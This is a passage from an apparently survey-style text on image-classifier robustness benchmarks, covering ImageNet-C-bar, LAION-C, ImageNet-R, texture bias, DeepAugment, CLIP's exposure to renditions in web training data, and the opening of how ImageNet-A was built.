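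Mintun and colleagues applied this measure to 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic alterations. The closer a scheme was to a corruption, the lower the error on that corruption tended to be. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was low for brightness, perhaps because brightness already varies widely between pictures.

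If augmentation methods improve results on ImageNet-C because their augmentations resemble its corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. Their test set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They chose the ten before looking at any augmentation method's results, and set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training would do about equally well on both sets. The table gives average errors without scaling by AlexNet's errors.

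| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over standard training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 |

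Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. Even the remaining gains depend on a few corruptions. Without blue noise and checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training.

To check whether the new corruptions were simply harder, Mintun and colleagues tested five strong models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and a network trained on a very large collection of loosely labelled pictures. Two did about as well on both sets or slightly worse on the new one, and three did 2 to 3 points better on the new one. So the losses seem to come from the augmentations.

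Resemblance can't fully explain these losses, though, because Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training photographs in the style of artworks, looks like none of the corruptions and also lost most of its advantage. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it may mainly help with fine-grained distortions, which are less common in the new set. They also found that augmentations do help with similar corruptions, and that adding dissimilar augmentations does little harm as long as a similar one is present. This favours broad mixtures such as AugMix, which are more likely to contain something close to an unknown corruption.

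Mintun and colleagues compare this to training with a tiny dataset, where the augmentations are the training examples and the corruptions are the test examples. ImageNet-C has only 15 of these test corruptions. They recommend choosing methods on one group of corruptions and testing them on a dissimilar group. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are unsuitable for this because they are too similar to the tested ones, as with speckle noise and Gaussian blur. The problem still matters because augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

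### What web-trained models have already seen

Researchers choose their augmentations, so they can leave out the corruptions used in the test. They have much less control over training pictures from the web. Researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Li and colleagues searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. A CLIP-style model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it learned from similarly distorted pictures of the same kinds of objects.

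Several results fit this explanation. According to *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), vision transformers trained on a small dataset are less robust to ImageNet-C's corruptions than ResNets of similar size, but after training on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, they are more robust to most of them. Larger collections also teach a model more about objects in general, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure.

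Models trained on computer-generated pictures provide a more direct test, because such pictures are usually clean. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) includes two models with similar accuracy on clean images. Under shot noise, SynCLR, which was trained on generated pictures, falls from 80.5% to 43.2%, while MoCo v3, which was trained on real photographs, falls from 76.7% to 57.1%. The paper attributes this difference to real photographs already containing common corruptions. But generated pictures also differ from photographs in other ways, and the two models were trained with different methods.

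Seeing distorted images in training doesn't guarantee that a model will classify them well, either. According to *BATCLIP* (2024), CLIP's accuracy falls sharply as corruptions get stronger. With a vision transformer as its image network, CLIP correctly classifies only 37.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures under the strongest Gaussian noise, even though there are only ten classes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models beat standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on the other shifts in its benchmark. A few noisy photographs with captions in the training data may not prepare a model for extreme noise.

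The most obvious way for a model to have seen a test is through near-copies of the test images in its training data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. ImageNet's own training set has them for only 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy is about 35% on drawings with no similar picture in the training data and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

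For each test image, Mayilvahanan and colleagues then found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining web data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. When they trained CLIP again on these data, its accuracy on the tests fell only slightly, so near-copies can't explain most of its success.

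The pruned collection still contained many other drawings and paintings. A later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes copies of test images from pictures that merely share their style. It found that CLIP does noticeably worse on renditions when trained only on natural photographs. Exposure to a style thus matters much more than exposure to particular images. Li and colleagues cite both studies to support their concern about corruptions, but they did not test it by removing blurred and noisy pictures from the training data. It is still unclear how much of a web-trained model's ImageNet-C score comes from exposure to such pictures.

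### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues instead looked for distortions that web pictures seldom contain. LAION-C has six of these, each at five levels.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | tile size 4 | tile size 28 |
| Glitched | shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
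| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short, slightly bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes in small patches from other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid | changes of 50 | changes of 150 to 255 |

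The distortions make different kinds of cues unreliable. Mosaic and Stickers fill the picture with misleading details, so a classifier has to use the whole image. Vertical Lines and Glitched destroy texture, which many networks depend on. Geometric Shapes requires the viewer to complete a partly hidden object, which even infants can do.

The underlying photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. People can't easily choose among 1,000 classes, so Li and colleagues grouped 285 of them into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair and tool. They removed pictures that showed objects from two broad classes or required special cultural knowledge. They used 273 photographs per broad class so that a 3% difference between models would be statistically significant. With six distortions at five levels, the 4,368 photographs become 131,040 test pictures. Some broad classes contain many more ImageNet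 classes than others, so a model's score for a broad class is the average of the probabilities it gives to the ImageNet classes inside it.

### Is LAION-C further from web pictures?

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and offered three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further out-of-distribution than ImageNet-C for models trained on LAION. One is a search of LAION for corrupted pictures, which shows convincingly that ImageNet-C's corruptions occur there. But they report no equivalent search for mosaics or glitch art, which people also post online.

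LAION-C's difficulty is further evidence that it is unfamiliar to models. Li and colleagues made a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C. The stronger models all score about equally well on it, while their scores on LAION-C vary widely. But a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. At its strongest level, the Geometric Shapes distortion covers 93% of the object, which would make the picture hard to classify however many similar ones a model had seen. Li and colleagues also set the strongest levels so that either people or a vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

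The remaining evidence is a feature distance, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers more often use to judge generated pictures. A network turns every picture in two collections into features. If μ_1 and μ_2 are the collections' average features, and the matrices Σ_1 and Σ_2 describe how the features vary, then

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1 Σ_2)^½),

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With features from a CLIP-trained vision transformer, the distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is the best of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on whether models get the answers right. It still compares whole collections as one network represents them, so it can't rule out that LAION contains a few thousand similar pictures.

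LAION-C also ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) is 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

Li and colleagues also claim that LAION-C separates models more clearly. For nine models pre-trained on LAION, they report a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, against about 10% on other test sets. Most of that spread probably comes from differences between distortion levels rather than between models. The four LAION-trained models in their main results average between 36.4% and 57.3% on LAION-C, and those averages have a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

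### Can anyone solve it?

Li and colleagues tested whether LAION-C's distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-style vision transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. It reached 90% to 98% on the other three distortions. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures hardly changed.

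So the pictures retain enough information to identify most of the classes, although some of the strongest distortions may be too hard. Even the fine-tuned model got only 47.7% right on the strongest Mosaic level. For Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the paper's results by level don't average to its overall figures, so it's hard to tell how much information survives at the strongest levels.

Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model's scores as upper bounds that no normal model should reach, but one model scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, above the fine-tuned model's 97.8%. They also think the fine-tuned model probably relies on spurious cues, so a model can classify a picture correctly even if nobody could make out the object in it. The experiment also supports the objection of Mintun and colleagues, because training on the tested distortions produced huge gains. LAION-C will lose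 its value in the same way as ImageNet-C if its distortions become common in training data, and Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis.

### People against models

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a laboratory. Each student classified 600 pictures. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so guessing would give about 6% accuracy. The students had practised on different distortions beforehand and received a small bonus for high scores.

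| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model overall on LAION-C is a large vision transformer called EVA, which averages 67.5%. The best human scores average 55.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet gets 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the pictures. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich could still call ImageNet classifiers decidedly subhuman at handling corruptions, but the best models now match the best people on three of LAION-C's distortions and easily beat them on the other three.

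The human scores are less precise than the models'. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people worked on each, and the 55.2% combines the best scores of different people. With 300 pictures per person and distortion, a score of 58% is uncertain by almost 6 points either way. This uncertainty is larger than the gap between people and models on Mosaic, Vertical Lines or Glitched. On the other three distortions, the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

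On Stickers, the models probably don't always see the objects better than the students do. At the strongest level, patches hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models rely on the bits of background that remain. A bit of sea, for example, suggests a hidden boat. The models had also learned which backgrounds go with which classes by training on more than a million ImageNet photographs, which came from the same sources as the test pictures. The students had no such training and had 2.5 seconds for each picture.

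The mistakes point the same way. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would predict. If p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. The new models make fewer mistakes than older ones, but their mistakes are no more like people's. Between models and people on LAION-C, κ ranges from about 0 to 0.45, much as it did for older models on other distorted pictures.

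### Do such images stand for anything met in use?

ImageNet-C's corruptions imitate real defects. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that ImageNet-C scores track performance on real blur and bad weather, while Taori and colleagues found little connection between artificial and natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues think both findings could be right, because the two studies used different pictures and gains on ImageNet-C should carry over only to real pictures that resemble its simulated corruptions.

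This defence doesn't apply to LAION-C, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose distortions that hardly ever occur. They argue that web data probably contain every realistic corruption, so only an unrealistic one can show how a model handles something new. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the user needs. Someone who installs a camera on a foggy road wants a classifier that works in fog, even if it learned to do so from foggy training pictures, so ImageNet-C is still informative for them. LAION-C is more relevant to a user who worries about defects that nobody has thought of. However, its six distortions are a small sample of those, and the results on ImageNet-C-bar suggest that success with one kind of distortion often doesn't carry over to another.

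The strongest levels are the hardest to justify. Xu and colleagues analysed an older set of human experiments with 65 combinations of distortion and level. In 11 of them, people did not do significantly better than guessing, and Xu and colleagues consider such pictures less useful for comparing people with models. They propose to measure distortions by how much they hurt people. Accuracy a first becomes log(a / (1 − a)), and the score is

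Δ = (mean on distorted pictures − mean on clean pictures) / standard deviation on clean pictures.

For example, if people average 2.9 on this scale for clean pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 1.4 for blurred ones, Δ is about −3.8. The same Δ then means the same human difficulty for blur as for noise. The level numbers in ImageNet-C and LAION-C don't guarantee this. A related problem, described in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), is that such tests are often based on the untested assumption that a higher severity makes a picture harder. Li and colleagues' laboratory results could be used to put LAION-C on a human scale, at least roughly.

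*Back to Source* (2026) uses all six distortions to test models that keep adjusting to unlabelled pictures while in use. A good score shows that a model can adapt to a strange distortion, which is a different ability from classifying distorted pictures without adapting first.

Real pictures also tend to have several defects at once. A photograph taken at night from a moving car may be dark, noisy, blurred and compressed. *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that ImageNet-C cannot capture how corruptions interact because it applies them separately. LAION-C too applies only one distortion to each picture.

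## ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys and other renditions

ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions, consists of pictures from the web that show familiar objects as paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos or embroidery, whereas ImageNet-C and LAION-C consist of photographs that a program has distorted. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, partly because people understand such pictures easily. In older experiments, people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 92% of ordinary photographs of the same classes, but only 36% of the renditions.

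### Collecting the renditions

ImageNet's makers told their annotators to accept only photographs. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected the paintings, drawings and other renditions that this rule excluded. They searched mainly on Flickr, combining the name of a class with a style or material, such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo" or "video game". Workers on Mechanical Turk then used a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface to select the pictures that matched the query, such as renditions of a lighthouse for "lighthouse cartoon". Finally, graduate students checked the remaining pictures by hand and removed any with a wrong label or more than one possible label.

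The finished set has 30,000 images from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues used a subset partly because renditions of some classes are hard to find, since people draw strawberries far more often than radiators. Other classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, are hard to tell apart in drawings, and a few, such as triceratops, already have many renditions in ImageNet itself. The researchers also wanted wrong answers to be obvious mistakes. They didn't fully achieve this, because the set still has 31 dog breeds, including toy and standard poodles, and a cartoon may not show a poodle's size.

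ImageNet-R also contains line drawings from an older test set, ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built that set for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" plus each of the 1,000 class names, with a filter for black-and-white pictures. They fetched 100 pictures per class, deleted the wrong ones by hand and aimed to keep 50. Where too few remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set's roughly 50,000 images hold somewhat less information than 50,000 distinct drawings would. Hendrycks and colleagues left the mirrored copies out of ImageNet-R. Scores are usually lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R, probably in part because ImageNet-Sketch includes all the classes that are easy to confuse. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet gets 27.6% right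 on ImageNet-Sketch and 39.8% on ImageNet-R. AlexNet gets only 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch.

### What reduces the error

The table shows top-1 errors from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The first column of numbers gives the errors on ImageNet's own photographs of the 200 classes.

| Classifier | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
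| with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 6.2% | 57.5% | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% | 41.8 |

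ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection, with about 21,000 classes. Pretraining on it gives the network roughly ten times as much labelled data but lowers the error on renditions by only 1.1 percentage points. This gain is close to nothing, because each score has a sampling error of about half a point either way with 30,000 test images, and scores also vary by chance between training runs. More photographs like ImageNet's evidently do little to help a network recognize cartoons.

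The gap in the last column is a poor guide to which method is best. Of the ResNet-50 versions, the one with adversarial training, which uses training images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network, has the highest error on renditions. It also has the smallest gap, because its error on photographs is high too.

The larger networks also do better on photographs, so we should expect some of their gain on renditions. We can roughly estimate how much with the bell-curve model that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNetV2. On its scale, ResNet-50's accuracy drops by 1.77 from photographs to renditions. The same drop would give ResNet-152 an error of about 61% on ImageNet-R, but its actual error is 58.7%. So a little over half of its 5-point advantage over ResNet-50 may reflect better accuracy in general.

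The gain from DeepAugment with AugMix can't be explained in this way, because the method cuts ResNet-50's error on renditions by almost 11 points while leaving accuracy on photographs about the same. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as evidence against Taori and colleagues' finding that data augmentation does little to improve robustness to natural shifts.

### How DeepAugment works

Most augmentation methods apply simple operations to a photograph, such as rotating it or changing its colours. DeepAugment instead passes the photograph through a neural network that outputs another picture, while randomly altering the network. Hendrycks and colleagues used two networks: EDSR, which turns small pictures into larger, sharper ones, and CAE, which compresses pictures and restores them. The procedure has four steps.

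1. Take the trained network and distort its weights at random, for example by setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them.
2. Feed in a training photograph.
3. Distort the signals between the network's layers as well, for example by negating a random part of them.
4. Save the resulting picture under the photograph's original label.

The program occasionally draws new weight distortions (with a 5% chance before each photograph in the published code), so the distortions vary across photographs. The distorted copies can have strange colours, smears and patterns, but the object usually stays recognisable. EDSR and CAE each produce one distorted copy of every photograph, and the classifier trains on the copies together with the originals.

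With copies from EDSR alone, ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R is 60.3%, and with copies from CAE alone it is 58.5%. Using both gives the 57.8% in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a version called Noise2Net, whose network has never learned anything. It consists of blocks of the form

output = x + ε · f(x),

where x is the block's input, f is a small network with random weights, and ε is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. This version reaches 57.6%, and all three sources of distortion together reach 56.0%. The method therefore doesn't depend on what EDSR and CAE have learned about pictures. Any source of sufficiently varied distortions may do.

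The objection that Mintun and colleagues raised about ImageNet-C applies here in a weaker form. Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks, and ImageNet-R contains many paintings, so style transfer's gain of 5.4 points may come partly from that resemblance. The objection applies less to DeepAugment, because nobody designed its distortions to look like embroidery or tattoos.

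### Texture bias

Hendrycks and colleagues think their results support the texture-bias hypothesis, which holds that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. A cartoon cat has the outline of a cat but not the texture of fur, so a network that relies on that texture will fail to recognise it.

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from an earlier experiment. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, began by showing silhouettes and outlines of objects to people and to four networks, and the networks did much worse. But such pictures look nothing like the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked texture.

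To avoid this problem, they made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They used style transfer, in which a network repaints one picture with the textures of another. One example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labels it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures in 16 broad classes, using only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and had 1.5 seconds to click on a class. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

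For each observer, the measure is

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

| Observer | Shape share |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue. There were many such answers because a good part of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. Still, the difference between people and networks is very large.

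The training data seem to be largely responsible. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the original textures with the styles of random paintings, and the network's shape share was 81%. They also tested networks that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network reaches a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Tiny patches are enough to solve much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn shapes.

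One objection is that the cue-conflict pictures contain more texture than shape. The texture fills the object and the background, whereas the shape is only a set of contours. According to *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), ResNet-50 chooses texture less often when the background is closer to white or when the object is smaller. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, since they depend on how the pictures were made. But people nearly always chose the shape in the same pictures, so the difference between people and networks remains.

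The high error rate on ImageNet-R alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since a network may fail on a tattoo simply because it has never seen one. Geirhos and colleagues distrusted their silhouettes for the same reason. The gains from style transfer and DeepAugment are better evidence, because both methods disturb texture and mostly keep shape. Speckle noise, a much simpler disturbance, gains less than 2 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure the shape share of their networks, so we don't know whether the networks that did better on renditions also relied more on shape.

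Results on ImageNet-Sketch support the same conclusion. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) describes a method that runs training pictures through random filters, which changes local texture and colour but keeps large shapes. This raised AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches from 10.3% to 18.1%, about the same as the 17.6% it reaches with Stylized-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach, penalising AlexNet in training when small patches were enough to predict the class, but this raised accuracy by only one point, to 13.1%.

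Disturbing texture in training helps with renditions, but AlexNet still gets more than four out of five sketches wrong, and ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix still gets more than half of ImageNet-R wrong. Texture bias is probably one cause among several. Renditions also change proportions, leave out parts and put objects in unusual surroundings, which could cause errors even in a network with no texture bias.

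### French shops and clothes seen from other angles

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same methods on shifts that barely change texture. StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shop fronts from Google's street photographs, in 20 classes such as bakery, bank, dentist and pharmacy. They trained networks on 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set has 10,000 pictures and differs from the training set in at most one of location, year and camera. The table gives error rates.

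| Network | Same conditions | Old camera | 2017 | 2018 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| with speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 29.5% | 57.4% |
| with style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| with DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 59.1% |
| with AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% | 55.4% |

An older camera or a different year makes little difference, but the error roughly doubles in France. None of the augmentation methods helps much in France. DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, makes ResNet-50 worse both in France and under the original conditions. AugMix lowers the error in France by 1.3 points, a small part of the 29 points that the move to France adds.

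Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the French result to different architecture and shop design. That is plausible, because distorted pictures of North American pharmacies don't show a network what French ones look like. The labels may also contribute. They come from Google Maps business listings, through both machine learning models and human annotators, so they could be less accurate for France. The mix of shops could also be different. The researchers tested only augmentation, not larger networks or pretraining, because Google's rules allowed each copy of the data to exist for only 30 days.

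Their clothing test, DeepFashion Remixed, covers more methods. It has 13 types of garment, and a picture can show several. The 48,000 training pictures show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is 100 if, for every type of garment, the network ranks all pictures that show it above all pictures that don't.

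ResNet-50 scores 77.6 under the training conditions and 55.1 on average across the eight shifts. It does worst when the garments are small (39.4) or heavily hidden (41.2). ImageNet-21K pretraining gives the best shifted average, 58.3, but it raises both scores by 3.2 points, so the gap stays at 22.5. AugMix, style transfer and ResNet-152 all gain about 2 points under shift and slightly more without it. Success on ImageNet-R is therefore poor evidence that a method will help with shifts in geography, size or viewpoint.

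### Are renditions new to web-trained models?

ImageNet-R tests distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet, which contains hardly any renditions, but it may not do so for models trained on other data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures labelled with their hashtags. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. On the bell-curve scale, its better accuracy on photographs would explain only about 8 points of that 33-point difference.

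Instagram users post a lot of art, so the model pretrained on Instagram pictures had probably seen many renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift for this model without looking at its training pictures. They contrast it with a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which hardly benefited from the pretraining. But the Instagram collection is about a hundred times the size of ImageNet-21K, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing renditions from the effect of training on more pictures.

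Two studies of CLIP come closer to an answer, because the researchers removed pictures from the training data and retrained the model. In the first, from 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 200 million LAION pictures plus ImageNet's training set. They deleted the LAION pictures that were closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set, measuring closeness with a CLIP model's features.

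They deleted 5.7 million pictures for ImageNet-R, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. They deleted 8.3 million for ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Even 44.8% is far above the roughly 14% expected from an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on photographs.

Other sketches remained in the training data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that CLIP might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Their second study found that at least 6.4% of the pictures left after pruning for all the test sets were renditions.

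In that 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to remove the whole style. They sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. A picture counted as natural if it kept fine texture, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. A tattoo on a clearly visible back, for example, was ambiguous. They used these labels to train programs that sorted the rest of the collection, and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures assigned to a group belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

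Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on collections of equal size. The table gives average top-1 accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from DomainNet, another collection of pictures in several styles. They made the cleaned versions by using the same programs to remove test images that didn't clearly belong to the intended style.

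| Training data (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP's accuracy falls by almost half on the rendition sets and by more than half on their cleaned versions, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changes. The strict sorting also removed many ambiguous pictures, but their absence probably doesn't explain the drop, because adding only clear renditions restores the full accuracy (middle row).

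The mix of objects is harder to rule out as a cause, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in the natural images. Some may be rarer there than in LAION as a whole. But a serious shortage of certain objects should also have lowered accuracy on photographs, and that accuracy did not fall.

CLIP doesn't need to train on very many renditions, though. The more natural images a model has trained on, the fewer renditions it needs to reach a given accuracy on them. So training on many photographs does help a model classify drawings.

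The cleaning also showed that some ImageNet-R images are not clearly renditions. Of 1,000 images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked by hand, 859 were renditions by their definition, 119 were ambiguous and 22 were natural. Their definition accounts for part of the disagreement, since a photograph of a sculpture or a plush toy can have a lot of fine texture. Models trained on photographs may classify such images more accurately, which would explain why the model trained without renditions does worse on the cleaned sets than on the originals.

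Recent models do much better on ImageNet-R than the ones in Hendrycks and colleagues' study. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) includes a CLIP-style model that correctly classifies 87.7% of ImageNet-R and 59.6% of ImageNet-Sketch without training on ImageNet. *IronViT* (2026) compares models on ImageNet and four shifted sets, including these two, and PE-Core and SigLIP2 have the best average accuracy. Both learned from web pictures with captions, but captions may not be essential. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, which learned from web pictures without captions, does comparably well on both rendition sets when researchers add a simple classifier trained on ImageNet photographs.

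Researchers also take renditions into account when they use CLIP-style models. For each class, the model compares a picture with a list of phrases, not just the class name. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced PE-Core, uses a list for ImageNet that includes phrases for a tattoo, a sculpture, a toy, an origami version and an embroidered version of the object. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr with many of the same words.

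High scores on ImageNet-R are useful to anyone who needs a model to label cartoons or toys, but they are weak evidence that the model could handle a style missing from its training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger collections, because the relative loss from leaving out renditions stayed about the same between 4 million and 57 million training pictures. This is an extrapolation, since the leading models train on billions.

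## ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that a classifier got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs of subjects such as dragonflies, umbrellas and school buses. Hendrycks and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* by keeping only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The "A" stands for "adversarial", a word researchers usually apply to pictures altered, often invisibly, to fool a network. Ordinary classifiers correctly classify at least 90% of ImageNet's own photographs of the same classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies 2.17% of the photographs in ImageNet-A.

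ImageNet's test photographs tend to be clear close-ups, and a classifier can classify many of them correctly using spurious cues, such as the pasture around a cow. The filter removes photographs for which such a cue works, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to see how classifiers do on the rest.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The selection had five steps.

1. Choose the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any mix-up between them would be a gross mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They avoided rare classes (snow leopard), things that had changed a lot since 2012 (iPod) and classes that often form the background of a picture (valley).
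2. Download photographs. They came from sites including Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, where users upload and label pictures of animals. The users' labels and tags supplied the class. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because the filter would have left some classes with no pictures at all.
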